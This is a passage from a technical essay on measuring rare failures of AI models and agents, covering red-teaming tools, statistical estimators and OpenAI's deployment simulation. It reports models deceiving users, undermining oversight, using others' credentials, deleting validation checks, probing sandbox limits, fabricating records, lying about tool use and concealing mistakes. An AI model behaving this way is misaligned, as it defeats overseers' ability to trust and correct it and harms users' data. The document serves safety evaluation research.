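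Anthropic first demonstrated Petri by using 111 such instructions on 14 leading models. The models' unwanted behaviour included deceiving people on their own initiative, undermining human oversight and going along with users who wanted to do harm. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Petri had found problems in every model, including Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 14 models are now old, but the result shows that a fairly short list of instructions can uncover a wide range of problems. Such a list is less suited to finding rare responses, which would very probably not appear in 111 conversations unless the agent happened to steer the model into a situation where they were much more likely.

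Agents' scenarios can also look artificial enough for a model to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore included changes to make the conversations more realistic. It also added 70 new scenarios.

Petri is for exploring, so its output is mostly a list of possible concerns. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures one behaviour the researcher has already named. The tool generates many scenarios in which the behaviour could occur, then scores how often it occurs and how severe it is. The first results covered 16 models and four behaviours, which Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists as delusional sycophancy, instructed sabotage over long tasks, self-preservation and a model's bias towards itself. Bloom's scores agreed closely with the researchers' hand-assigned labels and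 reliably separated normal models from ones given deliberate flaws. Like OpenAI's scores on hard cases, Bloom's frequencies are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

OpenAI also uses auditor agents with a lot of computing power. The agents can change the task and its surroundings, watch what the model does and adapt their next attempt. So far they have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to get past the limits of a sandbox to recover lost data, and making up replacement records without telling the user.

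A model might recover data or replace records after something has gone missing. A test of the file assistant that ended at the first deletion would miss both, so the test should probably let the assistant continue to see how it deals with the loss. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the agents needed or how often the models did any of this, so the list is useful for ideas but not for judging how dangerous the models are.

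When an audit exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company first validates the finding and then builds a new fixed test from it. Validation is important because an auditor agent can easily make a model appear to fail when it hasn't. For example, a simulated tool might report that a backup exists when it doesn't, and the model might then delete the original based on that report. OpenAI can use the new test to compare models and repairs, and to check whether its safeguards would have caught the behaviour. The company plans to make these audits a core part of its *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

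### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

A search can prove with a single example that a system is capable of a failure. To turn this into a failure rate, the developer also needs to know how often the situation arises. Let $P(x)$ be the share of real tasks that involve situation $x$, and $f(x)$ the probability that the assistant fails in it. The overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)f(x)$$

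A search looks for situations where the failure rate $f(x)$ is high. Suppose it finds two, and the assistant fails half the time in each. If one occurs in a thousandth of real tasks and the other in a ten-millionth, the first causes one failure in 2,000 tasks and the second one in 20 million. They look equally bad in the red-teamer's report. The developer can estimate $f(x)$ by running the same case a hundred times, but cannot estimate the situation's frequency $P(x)$ this way, because it depends on what users keep on their computers.

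The share of searches that find a failure isn't a failure rate either. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions from 18% of their starting positions, but the share kept rising as they allowed more computing time, so a longer search would have given a higher number for the same system. A later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision about once every 5,700 encounters in a set of nearly six million simulated from the same traffic model. The comparison is rough because the two simulations weren't identical.

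A search that finds few failures can be just as misleading. The system may be safe, or the search may have been short, or the red-teamers may have kept trying the same thing. Counts from two models are comparable only if equally good searchers spent about the same amount of effort on each, which is why Redwood assigned its contractors at random. Even then, the comparison shows which model is harder to break, which may not predict how often each model fails for users who aren't trying to break it.

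### The Good-Turing estimate

When red-teamers stop, they can use their own records to estimate roughly how much they have missed. Suppose they have recorded 200 failures and sorted them into types, and 12 of those types occurred only once. If the next failures come from the same process, about 6% of them should belong to types that aren't yet on the list.

This is the *Good-Turing estimate*. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the war. With $n$ recorded failures, of which $n_1$ belong to types seen only once, the probability that the next one is of a new type is roughly

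$$\frac{n_1}{n} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

This is because exactly 12 of the 200 failures are of a type that appears only once on the list. Each of those 12 would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199, so a failure drawn by the same process is new to such a person about 6% of the time. The 201st failure should be about as likely to be new to someone who has seen all 200. Chance could easily have produced 8 or 16 single occurrences instead of 12, so a rate anywhere from 4% to 8% would be unsurprising.

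The estimate doesn't show how severe the unseen types are or exactly how many there are. There are probably several, since a single type that made up 6% of all failures would almost certainly have appeared in the first 200. The estimate is a share of failures, not tasks. If the 200 failures came from ordinary use, where one task in 10,000 fails, the developer should expect about six failures of new types per million tasks. This calculation doesn't work if the failures came from red-teaming, because red-teamers don't encounter failures at the same rate as users.

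The result depends on how the developer defines a type. Counting lost photographs and lost spreadsheets separately gives more types that occurred only once, and so a higher estimate, than counting them together. The estimate also assumes that each failure is an independent draw from an unchanging process, which is often untrue of red-teaming. If a contractor finds one trick and uses it 200 more times, the list grows to 400 failures, still with only 12 types that occurred once. The estimate falls to 3%, although nobody has learned anything about the failures still missing. Counting each trick once per contractor would help a little.

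Failures that the judge can't recognise are never recorded, however common they are. A developer who checked only for missing files could record thousands of failures, see every type many times, and get an estimate close to zero even though the assistant regularly lied about its work.

The estimate doesn't carry over to a new model because retraining changes which failures occur and how often. Some types on the old list may disappear, and others that the old model never produced may become common. GPT-5.6 Sol began writing instructions to conceal mistakes during a training run, and a list of failures from an earlier model could hardly have contained any hint of this, even if few types on the list had occurred only once. Using the same model in a new setting causes the same problem. We might estimate from 200 failures on personal laptops that only 6% of further failures there will be of new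 types, but the share could be far higher once the assistant starts working on a company's shared servers, where other people's programs depend on the files.

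## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

Suppose a red-teamer asks the file assistant to clear out temporary files and, on one attempt, it deletes the owner's documents. The developer knows that this request can cause the failure, but not whether it does so once in 50 attempts or once in 5 million. A few hundred repetitions will give a decent estimate if the rate is one in 50, but will almost certainly produce no failures if it is one in 5 million. In that case, the developer needs a method that gets more information out of each attempt.

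### Repeating the same request

A single run of a test case gives a pass or a fail. If the developer runs it $k$ times, the share of runs that fail estimates the request's elicitation probability. Repeated runs can therefore distinguish between two requests that both passed on a single run. In 10,000 runs of each, one might fail 40 times, or 0.4%, while the other never fails, so its elicitation probability is below about 0.03% by the rule of three.

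Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without disguising the requests to get past the models' safeguards. They first generated one answer to each request from each model, always taking the most probable next word. They then generated 10,000 answers to each request from each model, with some randomness in the choice of words, and a judge model scored them all.

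| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 perform almost the same, with about five and three failures respectively. With 10,000 answers per request, the gap between them is very large. These percentages measure the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, so a request counts as a failure even if 9,999 of its answers were harmless.

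This makes the right-hand column very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail at least once on 63% of the requests. The judge flagged at least one of Olmo-3-7B's answers for only 17.9% of the requests, which suggests that its false-positive rate on those answers was at most about 2 in 100,000. The rate could be higher for models that refuse in a different style.

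A developer who knows the elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of the requests that users will send can work out the chance of at least one failure:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A few requests often account for most of this risk. Suppose 999 requests each have an elicitation probability of one in a million and one request has a probability of 1%. That one request causes about 91% of the expected failures, so a developer who wants to predict failures after release mainly needs to estimate the highest elicitation probabilities among the requests users will send.

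### Forecasting from the ten highest values

The worst request in a test of 1,000 is probably not as bad as the worst of the 100,000 that users will send. Jones and colleagues developed a way to predict the difference. Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that only one request in $n$ has a higher elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 requests gives a reasonable estimate of $Q(100)$ and a rough one of $Q(1{,}000)$, but it is too small to estimate $Q(100{,}000)$ directly.

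Their method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score that rises with it:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points tend to fall near a straight line. The researchers fit this line by least squares, extend it to a share of 1 in 100,000, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

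Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives some support for the straight line. It shows that the largest values from a wide range of distributions tend to follow one of a few standard forms, and the Gumbel form produces a line like this one. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel form here partly by analogy with how language models improve as training continues. That analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method rests mostly on how accurate its forecasts are.

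A straight line in the score means that the negative logarithm of the probability shrinks by the same proportion every time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of requests have elicitation probabilities above 0.0001 and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 0.001. In base 10, the negative logarithm has gone from 4 to 3, so it has shrunk by a quarter. Two more steps of the same kind give the forecast:

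| Share of requests | Negative logarithm | Elicitation probability exceeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

In this example, the worst of 100,000 requests would fail about once in 50 attempts, even though the worst of the 1,000 tested requests failed only once in 1,000 attempts. The method works with the score rather than the failure rate because continuing the tenfold growth between the first two rows would have given failure rates of 10% for the top 1 in 100,000 and 100% for the top 1 in a million.

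Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

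The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. With only ten points to fit, one unusual request can tilt the line.

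Most of these tests also simplified the failure. The researchers measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, which takes a single calculation and no sampling. They did not count the same information in different words as a failure. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword. In this test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed on more than half of attempts.

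The method's biggest weakness for release decisions is its assumption that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. If no test folder contains a link to live files, the ten highest values come from other weaknesses, and extending the line does not estimate how often links cause failures. People trying to misuse a model also change their requests as they learn what works. In addition, Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but a billion real requests is a million times the size of a 1,000-request test.

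The forecast is also difficult in practice, because measuring an elicitation probability of 0.0001 by repetition takes well over 10,000 answers, and the forecast needs such measurements for hundreds of requests. Jones and colleagues suggested *importance sampling* as a way to get them with less computation.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a rare failure rate with importance sampling, a developer samples answers from a substitute model that fails more often than the real one, then weights each failure according to how likely the real model was to produce it. Pollsters sometimes do something similar when they interview extra members of a small group to have enough to study, then count each one for less when they estimate national opinion.

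Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the real model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the substitute gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge labels $x$ a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate $\mu$ is the total probability of all the failing answers. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves it unchanged:

$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of $\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}h(x)$ over answers from the substitute. The developer can therefore draw $N$ answers from the substitute and calculate

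$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The weights $p/q$ are easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and the probability of an answer is the product of its words' probabilities. The estimate is correct on average as long as the substitute has some chance of producing every failure the real model can produce.

Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers and the substitute fails 20% of the time. In the ideal case, the substitute makes every failing answer 2,000 times more likely, so each failure has a weight of 1/2,000. Out of 500 answers from the substitute, about 100 will be failures, and the estimate will be

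$$\frac{100}{500}\times\frac{1}{2{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The number of failures will vary by about 9 either way, so the relative error is about 9%. To get the same relative error by direct sampling, the developer would need to see about 125 failures, which would take 1.25 million answers. The substitute therefore reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of 2,500.

Savings in practice are much smaller. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They made their substitute model by altering the internals of a copy of the original so that it behaved less safely, then blending it with the original to keep the two from differing too much. The method did about as well on behaviour that isn't dangerous, such as flattering the user or making up facts, although that test used only 20 questions for each trait.

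Most of the missing savings probably went on unequal weights. A formula from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, shows how much these matter. If the substitute fails at rate $r$, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{D}{r}\right)}$$

where $D$ measures how unequal the failures' weights are. It is zero when they are all the same, which gives the 9% above. If their standard deviation is ten times their mean, $D$ is 100 and the relative error for 500 answers rises to about 100%. That is still 20 times more efficient than direct sampling, but the substitute's high failure rate has lost nearly all its value.

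The lowest of Angell and colleagues' estimates are hard to confirm. They compared their results with direct samples of 10,000 answers, in which a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce a single failure on average. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 would fail about five times in a trillion, a rate too low to check by counting failures.

Angell and colleagues' estimates can also serve as inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each and estimated the failure probability of all 7,725 versions. The estimates for a random 30% of the versions accurately predicted the risk from the worst of the others. The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than predicting failures in real use, because a random split leaves versions of nearly every request in both groups.

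### When the substitute fails in the wrong way

Importance-sampling estimates can be correct on average even when almost every one is badly wrong. Suppose the file assistant deletes documents once in 10,000 runs of a certain request. Half of these failures happen because it redefines the HOME variable wrongly, and half because it uses a search pattern that matches too many files. The substitute makes the HOME mistake in 20% of runs but the pattern mistake only once in 100,000 runs, less often than the real assistant.

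Suppose the developer runs one batch of 500 from this substitute. It will contain about 100 HOME failures, each with a weight of 1/4,000. There is a 199 in 200 chance that it will contain no pattern failures, and the estimate will then be one in 20,000, half the true rate. Otherwise, a single pattern failure with a weight of 5 will raise the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. The estimate is correct only on average over all possible batches.

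The developer could not detect this problem from the data either. The 100 failures in a typical batch have equal weights, so the calculated error is only 9%. If the substitute had missed the mistake behind 99% of real failures instead of half, the estimate would be 1% of the true rate, and the calculated error would still be 9%.

This happens in practice. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared importance sampling with direct counts on programming tasks where the failure was insecure code. In one task, the substitute's failures included none of the insecure programs found by direct sampling, and the estimate was 1.3% of the directly measured rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2%. In another, a rare failure appeared once and the estimate was 11 times too high, though the direct count included only five failures.

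Long outputs make the weights harder to control because each weight is a product over all the words in the answer. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 words, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000. An agent's log can run to many thousands of words. Angell and colleagues give a formula for extending their method to conversations but tested the method only on single answers.

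### Extrapolating from a weakened model

To avoid relying entirely on reweighting, Reichherzer and colleagues start with two saved versions of a model, one trained less against the failure than the other. They use the difference between the two to create a series of versions that fail progressively more often. They scan the series without using labels to find a version that fails often enough to study but not almost every time, then sample and label 1,024 of its answers.

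The method uses the labelled failures to estimate the failure rate at that point in the series, and the probabilities of the words in those failures to estimate how quickly the rate changes from one version to the next. It then extrapolates back to the real model along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the weakened version fails 12% of the time and the rate falls fivefold with each step back, a model five steps back should fail about once in 26,000 answers.

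Of 41 of these estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 answers. Extrapolation gave 131% of the measured rate on the task where importance sampling gave 1.3%. Extrapolation did worse when the substitute covered nearly all the real failures, and in one such case its estimate was five times too high while importance sampling was close. A developer would find it hard to choose between the two methods, because checking whether the substitute covers the real failures requires the large direct sample that both are meant to avoid.

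The extrapolation method also mainly reduces the amount of labelling. On the simpler tasks, it needed about a quarter as many labelled answers as importance sampling with a carefully chosen substitute, but nearly as many answers in total. This reduction is more valuable when people do the labelling than when a program does. The evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

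### Training a better substitute

Yang and colleagues keep importance sampling but train the substitute specifically for it. They aim for one that fails much more often than the original model, in roughly the same ways. Their method, *iterative unalignment*, repeatedly adjusts the model to make the failure more common and penalizes moving too far from the original. It strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too unequal and relaxes it when they are stable.

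Training the substitute requires a signal that points towards the failure but no examples of it, which is an advantage when nobody has seen one. If the failure is an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes important data, the signal might be the probability of issuing a delete command. Many of the outputs this encourages will be harmless, which wastes some effort. A worse problem would be a signal that misses some ways of deleting data, because the substitute might then never learn them.

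For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. But most of these events were the appearance of a particular word. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently, by averaging the probability of the word at each step of many ordinary outputs. That probability was also an obvious signal for guiding the method. A developer who wants to estimate how often an agent will destroy data has no signal nearly as good.

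The estimates were also fairly rough. With 128 outputs from the trained substitute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 on average. That may be precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to tell whether a new version of a model fails half as often as the last.

### Splitting promising answers

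*Splitting* methods can also reach rare failures without a substitute model. They divide the path to a failure into stages and focus most of the effort on attempts that have already got part of the way. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to answers while the model is still writing them.

Suppose the model begins 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After 20 words, 990 look harmless and 10 seem more likely to fail. The method replaces them with 500 answers drawn from the 990 and 500 copies drawn from the 10. The 500 copies share the 10 original answers' total weight of 1%, so each has a weight of 1/50,000. The model then continues all 1,000 answers, with different random choices for each copy. If five of the copies fail and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5/50,000, or one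 in 10,000.

The estimate is correct on average however the method groups the answers, because whenever it copies an answer, it divides that answer's weight among the copies. Poor grouping only makes the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues first group answers by the model's internal activity, which can indicate how an answer will turn out before its text does. Later they switch to the judge's score for the unfinished text.

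In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that used only the judge's score was less than half as efficient as direct sampling, so efficiency depends heavily on the choice of grouping.

Liu and colleagues report that their best versions also beat Angell and colleagues' method. The average estimates in this test don't establish that, because the results varied so much that chance could explain the difference over 40 runs. The spread of the estimates is better evidence. By the same measure of efficiency, the older method did worse than direct sampling here, although it had saved a factor of 10 to 20 in Angell and colleagues' own tests. Because performance can differ this much between test settings, a developer has good reason to check any of these methods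 on a failure common enough to count before relying on it for a rarer one.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clear advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and re-estimated the rate from answers they had already collected. With the better groupings, weighted ensemble sampling stayed within about 2% of the direct count, while importance sampling came out 58% too low because its substitute had specialised in the original, narrower failure. A developer who decides halfway through testing to count attempted deletions as well as successful ones would have a similar problem.

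### Rare inputs and models with hidden workings

All these methods except Jones and colleagues' forecasts hold the request fixed and study the randomness in the answers. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had instead studied randomness in the inputs. According to Yang and colleagues, they assumed a model that always chooses the most probable next word, and estimated how often a random input would make it choose a particular one. They therefore used importance sampling to look for unusual inputs.

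*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that also varies the input but requires only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. RareTrap uses a separate open model to turn random numbers into prompts. It keeps the prompts that produced the most severe behaviour, generates similar ones that produce behaviour at least as severe, and repeats this at increasing levels of severity.

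The probability of the final level is the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. If 10% of prompts reach the first level, 10% of those reach the second, 10% of those the third, and 30% of those the final one, then

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.3 = 0.0003$$

so about 3 prompts in 10,000 cause the severe behaviour. Each step involves a probability large enough to measure with a modest sample, and Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

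This is the only one of the 2026 methods with results on large commercial models. The tests covered GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as ten open models. They measured excessively long answers and, in the open models, pointless repetition. A program can grade both by degree, which makes them much easier to score than a harmful deletion.

The larger limitation is that the probabilities refer to artificial prompts. Changing the open model that generates them changes the result, and Eshra and colleagues say that the figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in actual use. They are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, much like scores on a set of hard cases. An outside evaluator may have little choice, because the other new methods need access that companies rarely give:

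| Method | Access it needs | Failures tested |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from a weakened model | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | Insecure code |
| Iterative unalignment | The model's weights and a guiding signal | Particular words, sequences of words and profanity |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Internal activity and a score for unfinished answers | Toxic stories and harmful advice |
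| RareTrap | Prompts and answers only | Overlong and repetitive answers |

### A failure the judge can recognise

Most of these methods address rare responses, meaning failures on a request that the model handles properly nearly every time. They can also help with a rare situation that has already been identified. For example, a developer could build a folder containing links to live files, repeat the same request, and estimate how often the assistant follows the links. The overall failure rate would still depend on how many users have such folders, which sampling from the model cannot reveal. Methods that vary the inputs can estimate that overall rate only if the chosen distribution includes the dangerous inputs in realistic proportions.

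Every method also requires a precise definition of the failure, and a judge or program that applies it. In importance sampling this is the function $h(x)$, which specifies which answers count as failures. Splitting methods also require a measure of progress towards the failure, and the two methods that alter a model require a specified behaviour to make more common. Someone must therefore identify the failure before any of these methods can estimate its rate.

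The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate, sometimes with a large weight. In the ideal case, about 400 of the substitute's 500 answers are harmless, and a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would probably flag none of them. But a harmless answer has a weight of about 1.25, compared with 1/2,000 for a real failure. One false flag would therefore add 0.25 percentage points to the estimate and make the failure look more than 25 times as common as it is.

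A person could check all 100 or so flags in a day, whereas direct sampling of 1.25 million answers would produce about 1,250 false flags on top of the 125 real ones. Having fewer flags to check may be as valuable as the reduction in computing, since careful human labels are expensive. However, checking the flags doesn't reveal failures that the judge missed. If the judge detects only half the ways of destroying data, the estimate will leave out the rest.

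For an unseen failure type, $h(x)$ is zero for every answer, so the estimated rate is zero no matter how many answers the developer samples. With weighted ensemble sampling, the developer can at least rescore old answers under a broader definition, but only after somebody notices the new kind of failure.

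## Working from unlabelled traffic and few labels

Sampling from a model can show how often it fails on a given request, but not how often users make that request. A company that runs a popular assistant can find this in its records of past conversations, which also include folders and vague instructions that testers would not have come up with. But hardly any of the records have labels, and the replies in them came from an older model. The company can have the new model answer the same requests, but people can read only a tiny share of its replies.

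### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes *deployment simulation*, a method OpenAI uses to predict a model's safety before release. It starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, stripped of identifying information. The researchers pick one user message in each conversation and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. If a user had spent ten messages explaining which photographs mattered and then wrote "ok, delete the others", the unreleased model would get all ten messages and that last instruction.

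An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list. The researchers add any it finds, write instructions for a model judge to label each type, and freeze those instructions. The share of simulated replies that the judge flags is the forecast for the released model. After the release, the same judge labels a sample of real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates. If they changed the instructions in between, a higher rate might only mean that the judge had become stricter.

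Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 failure types they tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as help with violence, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and all conversations with attached files, so it would be a poor guide to how a file assistant behaves.

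### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation did best at predicting whether failures would become more or less common. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing sets of challenging prompts got it right in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of their six misses involved extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the scores couldn't indicate a change.

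The gap narrows to 20 correct against 16 when all 27 changes are counted, including the small ones. Some of the large changes also rest on very few outputs. For example, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the higher rate is only about four cases in a sample of 200,000.

The forecast rates were usually decent too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a failure occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

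However, simply predicting that each type of failure would be as common with GPT-5.4 as it had been with GPT-5.2 worked about as well. Deployment simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 types, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. Developers care most about large changes, which favours deployment simulation, but nobody knows before a release which types will change.

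The GPT-5.4 forecasts include some striking successes and failures. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

| Failure type | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast predicted a large fall in the rate, but the rate more than tripled, leaving the forecast about 21 times too low.

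To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. A faithful simulation would have produced the same failure rates as real use. For the worst forecasts the rates differed, so most of the error came from the simulated environment and relatively little from changes in what users asked. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they ran the model through different software from the live service. They have since corrected this, but it will take another round of forecasts to show how much it helped.

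Although the GPT-5.4 forecasts weren't strictly made before the release, they deserve more trust than the others, which were retrospective. OpenAI registered a set of predictions on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. The researchers then corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had favoured deployment simulation. After the corrections, deployment simulation still gave a better estimate than the challenging prompts for 6 of 9 types, but the researchers say this doesn't count as a confirmed result.

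### Looking for new kinds of failure

Deployment simulation can also reveal a new type of failure, because the audit isn't restricted to a list of known failures. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. They conclude that OpenAI could have caught it before the release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

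In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the audit found no new types of misalignment. Williams and colleagues infer that no such type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, because a type that common would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and very probably at least ten times. This inference holds only if the audit detects every new type that appears ten times or more, and one past success isn't enough to show that it does. The inference also applies only to the traffic in the sample, which excludes long tasks like those in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to conceal its mistakes.

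### One failure in ten million conversations

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and OpenAI simulates a million. The chance that it appears at all is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Even this is optimistic, because the simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation. If conversations have ten replies on average and the failure affects one of them, the chance drops to about 1%. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

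A larger sample would help with failures that old conversations can trigger, but not much with those that depend on something new. If the old file assistant couldn't reach shared servers, nobody will have asked it to clean one up, so replaying every recorded conversation wouldn't show the developer what the new version would do there.

For future work, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting the rates for this oversampling.

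### Simulating the tools as well

Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model connected to the live versions could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. The second model could consult the log of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and some live services that it could read but not change. To test the realism, they gave another model the real and simulated continuations of a task and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information,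 this fell to 11.6%.

OpenAI has since used simulated coding tasks in a release decision. Across more than 54,000 of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The comparison uses work that employees needed done, so it is better evidence about ordinary use than tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

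But a simulated tool can look realistic and still get the one detail that matters wrong. To reproduce the Claude Code incident, a language model simulating the file system would have to keep track of the links to live files and correctly predict what deleting through them would do. If its output showed only that the folder was now empty, the run would look like a success. For a file assistant, tests on a real file system on a disposable machine therefore give more reliable evidence than tests on a simulated one.

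A developer with few suitable records can simulate the users too. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in Brazil. Language models play both the customers and the bank's systems, so the conversation can change in response to what the agent says. The researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. The versions' failure scores in the simulated conversations were highly correlated with those in the real ones, although four versions are very few for measuring a correlation.

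Nubank uses the simulation to decide which agents to try on real customers, which seems a reasonable use. In a live trial, one agent chosen this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human help by 8.8 percentage points. But 250 conversations without a failure can only rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, and simulated customers can't show how often real customers get into unusual situations.

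### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. The team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the team correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

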